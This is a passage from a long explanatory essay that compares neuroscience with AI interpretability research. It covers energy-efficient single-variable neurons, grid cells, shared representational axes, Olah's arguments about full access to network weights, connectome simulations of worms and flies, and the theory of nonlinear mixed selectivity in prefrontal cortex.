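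One of the paper's theorems stated that a network reconstructing scrambled data does best, under the constraints, with single-variable neurons. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and the current version shows that the theorem is false unless each neuron's activity is a linear function of the variables. The counterexample encodes two variables, a and b, with four neurons, which carry the positive and negative parts of (a + b)/√2 and of (a − b)/√2. Because each neuron is silent for half of the range, none needs an offset. Every neuron mixes a and b, yet the code uses 0.67 units of energy, half the 1.33 used by the best linear code with the same limit on read-out weights. Four neurons carrying the positive and negative parts of a and b themselves would also use 0.67, so the mixed and single-variable codes are equally efficient in this setting.

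Real neurons split variables in this way. The retina has ON cells, which signal increases in light, and OFF cells, which signal decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* calculates when such a split is more efficient than a single channel. For a variable I that is never negative, a single channel is more efficient once the probability that I is zero exceeds the square of I's mean divided by the mean of I². If I is sometimes zero and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens when I is zero more than about 43% of the time. Above that level, a neuron can stay silent when the variable is absent. The gap in the original theorem therefore matters most for dense variables, such as light contrast, and the simulations with nonlinear networks are the only evidence that these variables still tend to end up in separate neurons.

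### Grid cells as a test case

A grid cell fires at regularly spaced places that form a triangular lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Cells in the same module share a lattice, shifted by different amounts. Recordings show that single cells do not blend two lattices, although in principle they could.

The offset argument explains this by treating a lattice as a sum of waves. Suppose a network has to represent cos t and cos 2t. Whenever cos 2t is at −1, cos t is at 0, so the two are never at their lowest together. A neuron that adds them needs an offset of 1.125, whose square is 1.27, while the squared offsets of two separate neurons add up to 2, so mixing is more efficient. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, both waves eventually come arbitrarily close to −1 together, the mixed neuron needs an offset of 2, and separate neurons are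 more efficient. Dorrell and colleagues proved both results for linear recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, and found the same pattern in recurrent networks with ReLU units. According to leading theories of grid cells, no module's frequency is a whole multiple of another's, so each module should have its own neurons.

The same reasoning addresses a conflict between two experiments from 2019. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues reported that grid cells shift their firing towards places where rats find rewards, so that the cells carry position and reward together. William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern but left it purely spatial. Whittington and colleagues had pointed out that Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day, whereas Butler's team alternated sessions with a fixed reward zone and sessions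 with scattered rewards. Whittington's team explained the conflicting results by statistical independence, but reward and position were not independent in either experiment. The range of possible combinations did differ, because scattered rewards allowed every combination of position and reward while fixed sites ruled some out.

To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward, and varied the share of rooms with fixed rewards. The networks kept separate units for position and reward until every room had fixed rewards, when individual units began to mix the two. This matches both experiments, but the researchers already knew those results when they built the theory. A stronger test would vary the share of fixed-reward sessions in rats and look for the same abrupt change.

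### Shared axes across brains and networks

If biological constraints select particular axes, different individuals should have similar neurons as well as similar population geometry. Standard comparisons can't show this because they ignore rotations, so Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that pairs individual neurons across two populations. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested several kinds of recordings from different brain systems for special axes and found that the axes were consistent across individuals. These axes also reduced the number of active neurons and the wiring needed downstream, much as an energy argument would predict.

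These results do not separate brains from artificial networks as sharply as this view requires. Khosla and colleagues also found consistent axes across artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between networks and brains trained on or exposed to the same kind of input. To find the cause, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers, pushing one layer of each either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. In every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They attribute the shared axes to activation functions such as the ReLU. The experiment did not include networks trained without either push, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from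 a benefit of sharing axes and how much from harm done by pushing networks away from them.

Consistent axes can also be hard to read, since two animals could share neurons that respond to the same odd blend of properties. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) points out that researchers have considered neuron-by-neuron matching worse than flexible linear mappings at predicting a new subject's responses, which suggests that individuals share their axes only in part.

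### How far the argument reaches in cortex

One objection to this view is that much of the cortex does not look like a collection of single-variable neurons. Mixed selectivity is common in prefrontal cortex, and a survey of 43 regions of mouse cortex found that neurons within a region rarely fall into distinct functional classes. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from the hippocampal region and prefrontal cortex. They note that in vision, researchers often do not know what task the neurons are solving or how, so it is hard to say what a constrained solution should look like.

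The theory can accommodate a good deal of mixing, since it predicts mixed neurons whenever extreme combinations of variables are missing. Dorrell and colleagues add that some mixing may be an artefact of variables the experimenter hasn't measured. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but free to take any combination, and each unit tracked one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have seen mixed units, because the units for the third would have appeared to respond to the other two. Dorrell and colleagues don't think this explains all mixing. They accept that the brain needs cells tuned to both position and velocity to update its estimate of where the animal is.

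This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, because someone who finds a mixed neuron can always suppose that a corner of the range was missing or that the experiment overlooked a variable. The theory makes a risky prediction only where researchers know the relevant variables and control their joint range in advance, as in the reward experiments. Researchers studying natural vision can't meet either condition.

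Even a neuron that follows one variable may be hard to interpret. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, whose firing rates vary smoothly between the kind of image that activates them most and the kind that activates them least. A baseline firing rate lets such a neuron signal in both directions, as the offset does in the example. But the images at the two ends can differ in colour, texture and shape, so the neuron's single axis may not match a single human concept.

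### Units without the constraints

The offset argument predicts that energy use won't favour readable units when artificial units can go negative. Such units need no offset, so for the a and b of the example, the aligned and mixed codes both use 0.67 in energy. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested something close to this. They trained recurrent networks on eleven simple cognitive tasks, using either softplus units, whose activity is always positive, or tanh units, whose activity lies between −1 and 1. They compared two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. If separate units serve the two tasks, deleting one set should harm one task and spare the other.

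On an index of how selectively deleting units damaged one task, the softplus network scored 0.59 and the tanh network scored 0.00. But when Saha and colleagues looked for a rotation that separated the tasks and deleted directions instead of units, the tanh network scored 0.37, and it scored 0.47 when they allowed any well-behaved linear transformation. The tanh network had separated the two tasks along directions that did not line up with its units. Because the networks had the same tasks but different activation functions, the comparison is good evidence that sign matters for whether single units are readable.

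Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing models. In the image model Swin-Base, a linear transformation clearly separated an image's content from its style, but no division of the units did. In language models, syntax and meaning could also be separated by direction but not by unit. For these models, they checked only which images or sentences lay close together in each set of directions. They did not delete either set, so the evidence that the models use the two sets separately is weaker than for the recurrent networks.

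Many language models combine both departures from the biological case. The residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, can be negative and, like word embeddings, has no privileged basis. Within their layers, models such as Llama use gated units, which multiply two sums and can therefore be positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder restores some of the missing constraints because its latents are non-negative and sparse. Whittington and Dorrell cite the success of sparse autoencoders as a sign that non-negativity and low energy use make networks easier to interpret in general.

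But InceptionV1 uses ReLU units throughout, and it still has a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Ordinary training penalizes large weights but not activity, so it doesn't meet one of the theory's conditions. The theory also assumes that the layer has at least as many units as there are variables to represent, and *Convex Efficient Coding* requires more neurons than data points for its general results. A network that stores more features than it has units cannot give each feature its own unit. The offset argument doesn't determine which features will then share a unit, and nobody knows whether the cortex has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

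## The view that full access makes artificial networks a different problem

Researchers can count the units of an artificial network and read the exact strength of every connection between them, but nobody can yet do both for any animal's brain. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of *Zoom In*, argued in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that this difference matters a lot in practice. Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience but is struck by "how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's". Since neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain after decades of work, Olah thinks interpretability researchers should use every advantage they have.

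### Olah's six advantages

Olah first compares recording in the two fields. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells, has little choice over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. The recordings are noisy, and synapses fatigue. Interpretability researchers often record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images. If they need more data, they can return to the same units, unchanged.

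Researchers also have an artificial network's weights. A wiring map of a brain, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but often not whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, or how strongly. Researchers know all of this for an artificial network, as well as the formula each unit computes, so in principle they can work out what the network does from its weights alone, which Olah calls tricky but possible.

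The third advantage is weight sharing. InceptionV1, a convolutional network, applies the same detectors at every position in an image, so anyone who understands one copy of a detector understands them all. By a generous count, its early layers have about 1,000 distinct units, while the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. This advantage has shrunk since 2021. Llama 3.1 8B also reuses its weights at every position in a text, but its gated layers have about 460,000 distinct units, too many for people to study one by one. Some brains also have repeated structures. *Connectomes*, a review of wiring maps by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), describes how the repeated columns of the fly's visual system let researchers sort thousands of neurons into a few hundred cell types.

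Fourth, researchers can build an input to make a unit fire, as they did for the cat-and-car unit, which helps to separate what the unit detects from things that tend to appear alongside it. Neuroscientists have imitated the method by training an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses and then optimizing an image for that network. Olah points out that such an image may contain things that excite the artificial network but not the neuron. Even in artificial networks, the constraints that keep the images natural-looking also shape them, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the method can produce compelling pictures only weakly tied to what the network computes.

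The fifth advantage is precise intervention. Neuroscientists can silence or activate chosen neurons with optogenetics, which makes the cells respond to light, but interpretability researchers can set any unit to any value and edit single weights. They have removed trees and windows from generated images by silencing units, and made a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues wrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the model, a demanding test of whether they understood the part they replaced.

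Finally, different research groups can study the same network. Olah and colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and others can check this or build on it. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell usually loses access to it soon afterwards, and nobody else can record from it. Olah adds that the work raises fewer ethical problems than animal experiments.

Another advantage, missing from the list, is that a network's developers know what they trained it to do and on which data, whereas neuroscientists have to guess what a brain area's task is. But outside researchers can't get the weights of the strongest commercial models, and companies that release weights usually keep the training data private.

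### The keynote in Lisbon

Olah presented a version of this argument in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Olah asked the organizers not to post the talk, but an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), reconstructs it from notes and related articles.

According to this account, Olah argued that brains and language models both have neurons but language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either. He therefore asked neuroscientists to help. Access set the two fields apart in the 2021 essay, but in the keynote it became a reason for neuroscientists to switch to studying language models. That makes sense only if their skills are useful for more than coping with missing data.

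The audience does not seem to have liked the talk. They applauded an openly hostile question, and some posted memes in the conference chat. The writer accepted both of Olah's points but thought they did not match the audience's interests, because scientists who want to understand intelligent systems in general have mostly moved into AI research, while those who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals. The writer was also exasperated by Olah's claim that the audience had two to three years to influence the impact of AI. The audience may therefore have objected as much to the tone as to the argument.

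Drawing conclusions about brains from language models is also open to doubt. If Whittington and Dorrell are right that biological constraints make neurons easier to interpret, a language model could be harder to understand than a brain in one respect, even though researchers can measure it far better.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how well neuroscience's standard methods work when no data are missing. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. Other researchers had already photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated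 the games as an animal's behaviours.

They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. A further 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. These transistors only help carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need at that point, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

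Jonas and Kording then treated each switch-on of a transistor as a spike and plotted tuning curves for the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clean peak. But none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

Methods that analyzed many transistors at once did little better. Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six components and found that some of these followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes information. They also tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped to predict later activity in another, which revealed some true influences and missed others. None of the analyses revealed the basic cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches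 an instruction, decodes it, and changes the contents of its registers (small stores of numbers).

These results count against both tuning curves and population methods, since both failed on the same complete data. But Jonas and Kording lacked one kind of access that interpretability researchers have, because they could not run their own code on the chip. They point out that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also think better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

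A chip is also very different from a brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial networks as a better test of neuroscience's tools. Like brains, these networks contain many simple units working in parallel, and some networks predict recordings from visual cortex well. Lindsay counts it as a benefit that researchers don't already know how a trained network works, because people who know the answer in advance may credit a method with finding it.

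Lindsay suggests grading each method on each network. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret. The next three, in ascending order, are for results that make sense but suggest no experiment, results that suggest one, and results that an experiment confirms. For example, Lindsay imagines a network that classifies handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might split the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If deleting the noise components improves classification, the method earns the top grade. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and to publish every result, including failures.

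Several studies had already run tests of this kind. They found that an artificial unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it, and that strong selectivity can even go with worse performance. Lindsay concludes that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". The proposal can't cover every method, since ordinary artificial networks lack the random variation and the rhythms that some neuroscientists study. A method that works on complete data could still fail on the few hundred cells of a typical recording, so researchers would also need to test it on small samples of a network's units.

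### Wiring maps of the worm and the fly

The nearest biological equivalent to reading a network's weights is a complete wiring map. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its map nearly 40 years ago. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the map with how signals travel. Across 113 worms, they activated neurons in the head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. They found reliable responses in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. Many pairs that the map connects directly showed no response, and some showed strong responses where the map would predict almost none.

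Randi and colleagues also simulated the worm's network using the map, connection signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. The simulated responses agreed poorly with the measured ones, even after the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid to cells they do not touch. In mutant worms with a defect in this signalling, the map predicted responses better, though still not well.

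In a follow-up, *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the overall organization of the two networks. The neurons that control the worm's throat form a separate group in both, but many other standard features "differ dramatically", according to a conference abstract on this work, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*. Combining the wiring with recordings helps. The model in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers about 15 neurons involved in crawling and more than 100 that feed into them, and takes its unknown parameters from whole-brain imaging. It reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*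 likewise addresses the mismatch by fitting a wiring-based model to recordings made while neurons were stimulated.

Researchers now have wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and they have made some correct predictions from wiring alone. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a case in which researchers inferred from the map that certain visual cells form a circuit that detects shapes, and later recordings confirmed it.

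Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran an entire connectome as a network of 172,433 spiking neurons inside a simulated fly body. They trained nothing and took the remaining parameters from an earlier model. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources placed around nine arenas. When the neurons' partners were shuffled but each neuron kept the same number and signs of connections, it reached 18%.

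The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and seven behaved as they should. One of the others, an escape pathway, relies partly on an electrical connection between neurons that the map does not include. It worked once the researchers added a substitute by hand.

The simulation also coded odours differently from a real fly. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons in the main centre for learning about smells. In the simulation, an odour activated 68% of them, and two different odours activated largely the same cells. When Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7% of the cells. So the same wiring can produce a dense or a sparse code, depending on connection strengths that the map does not give.

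Missing physiological data can also reverse a conclusion about wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) simulated odour learning in the fly with the real connections from Kenyon cells to their targets, and with those connections shuffled. The real wiring was more accurate by 0.09, even when the unknown parameters were tuned separately for each version. When Liu allowed only parameter values consistent with measurements from flies, the shuffled wiring was more accurate by 0.09. The result depended on which type of Kenyon cell was most active. At the proportions that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all, so the model must be missing something. Other findings, including the importance of the wiring that maintains the fly's sense of direction, held in every comparison.

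These results show how much information neuroscientists lack when they know the wiring but not the physiology. They are not evidence that complete access would fail, because researchers who have an artificial network's weights and its units' formulas don't have to guess at any physiology.

### What a known objective settles

A loss function is the formula that training minimizes, such as the error in predicting the next word. Knowing it should help researchers work out which features a network needs, and a study of the fly's visual system suggests that even an assumed objective can be informative. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, researchers built networks with the fly's wiring and trained the unknown parameters on a visual task. The trained networks predicted whether cells prefer light or dark and which direction of motion they prefer.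 Networks with the same wiring and random parameters predicted the light or dark preference correctly but did poorly on direction. Training on the task with only coarse wiring information also worked poorly.

But the task and the wiring did not determine what each cell does. Liu points out that the 50 trained networks included two groups with almost identical average errors on the task, 5.297 and 5.316, and that one cell type preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups.

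Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this kind of variation in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. Networks that performed a task about equally well could have very different internal solutions. More complex tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar but their weights less similar. If this holds generally, we can learn more about a network's joint activity than about its individual connections from knowing its objective.

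The symmetries that Whittington and Dorrell describe are part of the reason, since a loss that depends only on the output is the same for a code and for a rotated version that the next layer undoes. Knowing all the training data is also not enough to tell what a model has learned. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe models trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws exactly. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Researchers also can't rule out a feature because the training task doesn't require it, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models encode properties of language that they don't need for the task.

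A modern chatbot's objective is also hard to state as a single formula. Serre and Pavlick explain that developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate examples written by people, and then to produce answers that people prefer. The last stage depends on human judgments that nobody can fully write down.

Developers' control over training may be more useful than their knowledge of the objective, because they can change the loss, train again and see which features appear. Bricken and colleagues did this when they tried to produce monosemantic units by encouraging sparse activity. Neuroscientists can train an animal on a new task but cannot rerun its evolution with a different objective.

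### Disputes that remain when nothing is missing

Full access settles some of neuroscience's disputes for artificial networks. Researchers can look up whether a connection excites or inhibits, and two groups can check whether they are discussing the same unit. Researchers can also more easily investigate whether a unit's mixed tuning comes from a variable nobody measured, because they can vary any part of the input, although they cannot test every input.

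The dispute between the neuron doctrine and the population doctrine may not come only from limited recording. Lindsay suggests that neuroscientists relied on single-cell tuning partly because they could once record only one cell at a time. Interpretability researchers could always record every unit, yet they too came to doubt how much single units explain. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they took some of their early habits from neuroscience. But the more recent disagreement about whether features are directions or curved surfaces arose in networks where every activation was available, so missing data can't be its cause.

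Olah also distinguishes access from understanding. Olah's informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which someone still has to reverse-engineer.

Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability can learn from neuroscience about what different kinds of evidence can establish. One example is the difference between information that is present and information that is used. In people, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Similarly, how accurately researchers can read a property from a language model's activity does not necessarily track how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

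Experiments that silence a component can mislead too. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing disturbed circuits further along, which made the region look more essential than it was. In a language model, removing an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, can have the opposite effect. Later parts of the model may partly compensate, so the head can look less important than it was. More precise tools don't solve this, because the rest of the system still responds to the intervention.

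Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a component performs and to predict what should and should not change when they disturb it. Experiments on mice show how several interventions can reveal more than a single intervention does. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts a mouse's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover in time for the movement. These results suggest that each side can hold the movement plan and restore it in the other.

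Another recommendation is to look for what stays the same across networks and training runs, and to adjust the level of explanation to match. For example, SAEs trained separately on the same model may learn different latents, while each SAE's latents together span much the same directions. A claim about those shared directions would then be safer than a claim about any one latent.

Hu and colleagues offer these principles as a guide but do not test whether following them leads researchers to better explanations. Interpretability researchers have also learned some of what neuroscience might have taught them through their own work. Several of the paper's examples come from that work, including the discovery that models compensate for missing attention heads.

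## Mixed selectivity in cortex and what it is for

Neuroscientists have an explanation for neurons with several meanings that interpretability researchers lacked when they first found polysemantic units. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules, respond to seemingly arbitrary mixtures of task variables. According to the theory of mixed selectivity, these mixtures are useful because they let downstream cells extract many more distinctions than they could from a population of cells that each respond to a single variable.

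### Pure, linear and nonlinear tuning

Suppose an experimenter varies the colour and the shape of an object. A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one of the two, for example if it fires faster for red than for blue and ignores shape. It has linear mixed selectivity if both matter but each adds a fixed amount:

rate = baseline + f(colour) + g(shape)

If the neuron's baseline is 5 spikes per second, and red adds 10 and square adds 5, it fires at 20 for a red square. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the other. A neuron that fires at 40 for a red square, but matches the first neuron's rates for the other three objects, is nonlinear because red and square together add more than the sum of their separate effects.

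The two-unit code rotated by 45 degrees, described earlier, is linear mixing, since each unit carries a weighted sum of two features. The theory of mixed selectivity is mainly about nonlinear mixing.

### What a third neuron adds

Suppose two variables, a and b, can each be "no" (0) or "yes" (1). Neuron A is pure and fires at a rate of 1 when a is "yes", and neuron B does the same for b. The four possible conditions then form the corners of a square in activity space. A downstream neuron fires if a weighted sum of A and B exceeds a threshold, so it responds to the corners on one side of a straight line across the square.

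Such a reader might need to respond to any subset of the four conditions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. A line can produce 14 of them: the two in which all corners have the same label, the eight that single out one corner, and the four that divide the square into opposite sides. The other two are "exactly one of a and b is yes" (exclusive or, or XOR) and its opposite. To compute XOR with weights u and v and threshold t, a reader would need u > t and v > t, so u + v > 2t. It must not respond when both variables are "no", so t ≥ 0, or when both are "yes", so u + v ≤ t. These conditions can't all hold, because 2t < u + v ≤ t would require t to be negative.

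Adding a linear mixed neuron doesn't help. Its rate is already a weighted sum of A and B, so the four conditions still lie in a plane. But suppose neuron C fires only when both variables are "yes":

| a | b | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. C lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, so the conditions now span three dimensions instead of two, and a linear readout can separate them in any of the 16 ways. To give the conditions any values y₀₀, y₁₀, y₀₁ and y₁₁, the readout needs a constant y₀₀ and weights of y₁₀ − y₀₀ on A, y₀₁ − y₀₀ on B, and y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀ on C.

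Neurons A and B already contained all the information needed for XOR, and C only put it into a form that a simple readout can use. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), who helped develop the theory, stress this distinction, arguing that information must be explicit, meaning accessible to the next structure. They also hold that a mixed neuron's firing means nothing without the activity of other neurons to disambiguate it. This view is one of the clearest versions of the population doctrine.

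### Prefrontal neurons in a memory task

The main evidence for the theory comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two objects in turn and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition version of the task, it then saw a test sequence and reported whether the sequence matched. In the recall version, it saw several objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. Each sequence used two different objects from a set of four, so there were 12 possible sequences and, across the two versions of the task, 24 conditions.

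Many neurons responded to mixtures of the task version, the first object and the second object. Rigotti and colleagues first checked whether this mixing obscured the information about each one. They modified the data so that no single cell's average response distinguished, say, recognition from recall. The population's activity still distinguished them, because a cell could fire more during recall for some sequences and less for others. With enough neurons, a decoder can use these differences to tell the two tasks apart.

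They then estimated the representational dimension, the number of independent directions that the activity spans across conditions. To do this, they counted the labellings of the conditions that a linear reader could reproduce reliably on noisy trials. That number grows roughly exponentially with the dimension, so they could infer the dimension from it. Counting directions in the raw data doesn't work, because noise alone makes the 24 points span as many dimensions as the number of neurons allows.

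The count also depends on the number of neurons, and 237 cells might be too few to show how large it can get. To simulate a bigger population, the researchers resampled the cells by swapping the objects' identities. For example, a neuron that preferred one object in first position could also supply the responses of an imaginary neuron that preferred a different object there. Four objects can be relabelled in 24 ways, so one recorded cell can stand in for up to 24. This assumes that the monkey's brain treats the four objects alike, which is reasonable for arbitrary pictures.

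For comparison, the researchers simulated a population of pure neurons. Such a population spans at most eight dimensions in this task, however many neurons it has: one for the task version, three for the first object, three for the second, and one for the overall level of activity. The 24 conditions can be labelled in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways, and a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear reader of a pure population can produce fewer than 5% of these labellings. The recorded neurons came close to the maximum of 24 dimensions, at which a linear reader can produce every labelling.

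Rigotti and colleagues then compared correct trials with errors. On error trials the dimension collapsed, although the identities of the remembered objects were still about as easy to decode. They traced the collapse to the nonlinear part of the neurons' tuning. The monkeys therefore seemed to fail when the information was present but in a format that was harder to use. This links mixed selectivity to behaviour, not just to what a decoder can do in principle. The link is still a correlation, since a lapse of attention could have reduced the dimension and separately caused the error.

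Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. Vaccari and colleagues report that linear mixed selectivity appears only marginally in recordings, so "mixed selectivity" usually means the nonlinear kind. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal cortex. Both findings can be true if many neurons respond to only one task variable or don't respond to the task at all.

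Useful nonlinear mixing also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (2025) describes showing two monkeys eight stimuli that posed a problem no linear boundary in the space of the stimuli's features could solve. Linear classifiers using the activity of 93 neurons in V2, the second visual area, could separate the stimuli in each of three ways with over 75% accuracy. The three separating directions were at right angles, so a downstream readout could use one without disturbing the others.

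### Mixing as protection against noise

The XOR argument applies only when the brain needs to compute unusual combinations. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that nonlinear mixing is useful whatever the task, because it makes messages easier to recover from noise. They borrow from information theory the idea of a channel code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can still identify it after corruption.

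In their model a stimulus has K features, such as shape and colour, and each feature takes one of n values. A code of order O has one neuron for every combination of O feature values. An order-1 code is therefore pure, with one neuron for "red" and another for "square", while an order-2 code has a neuron for "red square". (Johnston and colleagues count linear mixing as pure.) Three quantities describe each code:

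- the number of neurons, C(K, O)·nᴼ
- the energy used for each stimulus, C(K, O), measured as the sum of squared spike rates
- the squared distance between the two most similar stimuli, 2·C(K−1, O−1)

Here C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O features out of K. The distance matters because noise causes an error when it pushes the activity more than halfway from one stimulus to another. Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2O/K, which increases with the order of the code. For the same energy, codes with more mixing therefore place stimuli further apart. With six features of ten values each, the formulas give:

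| Order of the code | Neurons | Energy per stimulus | Smallest squared distance | Squared distance per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 60 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 (fully mixed) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Small increases in the distance between responses can greatly reduce errors. With two shapes, two colours and an energy of 2 for both codes, the responses to the most similar stimuli are 1.41 apart in the pure code and 2 apart in the mixed code. If each neuron's noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance of mistaking one such stimulus for the other is about 0.23% in the pure code and 0.003% in the mixed one. Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes often make orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes.

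The fully mixed code in the table is extremely sparse, with a single active neuron for each stimulus. But Johnston and colleagues point out that the benefit comes from the number of dimensions, not from sparsity. Rotating the code so that almost every neuron changes its rate for every stimulus leaves the distances and the reliability the same. The rotated code also looks more like the varied responses of real neurons, though it might be harder for a brain to build.

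Mixing requires more neurons, a million instead of 60 in the example, whereas superposition is a way of coping with too few units. Mixing can also make errors larger. In a fully mixed code, every wrong stimulus is equally far from the right one, so an error can turn a red square into a blue triangle, while the most likely errors in a pure code change only one feature. Less mixing may therefore be better when the size of the brain's errors matters more than their frequency. Johnston and colleagues show that the best amount of mixing depends on which matters more and on how broadly the neurons are tuned.

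Their result assumes that noise is independent across neurons and equally strong in all of them, but the variability of real neurons grows with their firing rates. The result also seems to conflict with the energy argument for single-variable neurons, though that argument mainly concerned linear codes that reproduce their variables without noise. To support their account, Johnston and colleagues present recordings in which neurons mix variables nonlinearly even though this doesn't make any behaviourally useful distinction easier to read. The reliability theory predicts mixing in this case, but the theory of flexible readout does not.

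### Do neurons fall into categories?

Neuroscientists agree that many cortical neurons have mixed selectivity but have argued over whether the mixtures follow a pattern. A region has a categorical code if its neurons form groups with similar tuning inside each group, and a category-free code if their tuning varies continuously. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, separate this question from whether neurons are mixed. For example, a hundred neurons that shared the same mixture of colour and shape would be both mixed and categorical.

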